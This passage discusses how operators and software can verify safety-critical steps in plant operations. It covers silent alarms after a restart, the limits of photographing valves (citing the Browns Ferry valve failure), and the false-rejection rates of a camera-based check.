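The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Restarting a data unit might silence its alarm even if there were ammonia in the air, so a silent alarm would not mean the crew could safely return.

When a person turns a valve by hand, there may be no log to consult. The operator could provide some evidence by photographing the valve afterwards, and software could compare its position with the one requested. The photograph would have to include the valve's label to show that it was the right valve. It would also show only the outside of the valve. At Browns Ferry, the disc had come off inside the valve, so a photograph would have been as misleading as the lights were.

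Mistakes by the image software would matter too. Suppose operators fail to complete 30 of every 1,000 requested steps, and a camera check catches 90 percent of these failures but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the steps done correctly. It would catch 27 of the 30 failures but also reject about 49 correct steps. Nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong, and operators might start to dismiss them. It would be safer for the software to request a second photograph or a sensor reading before rejecting a step.
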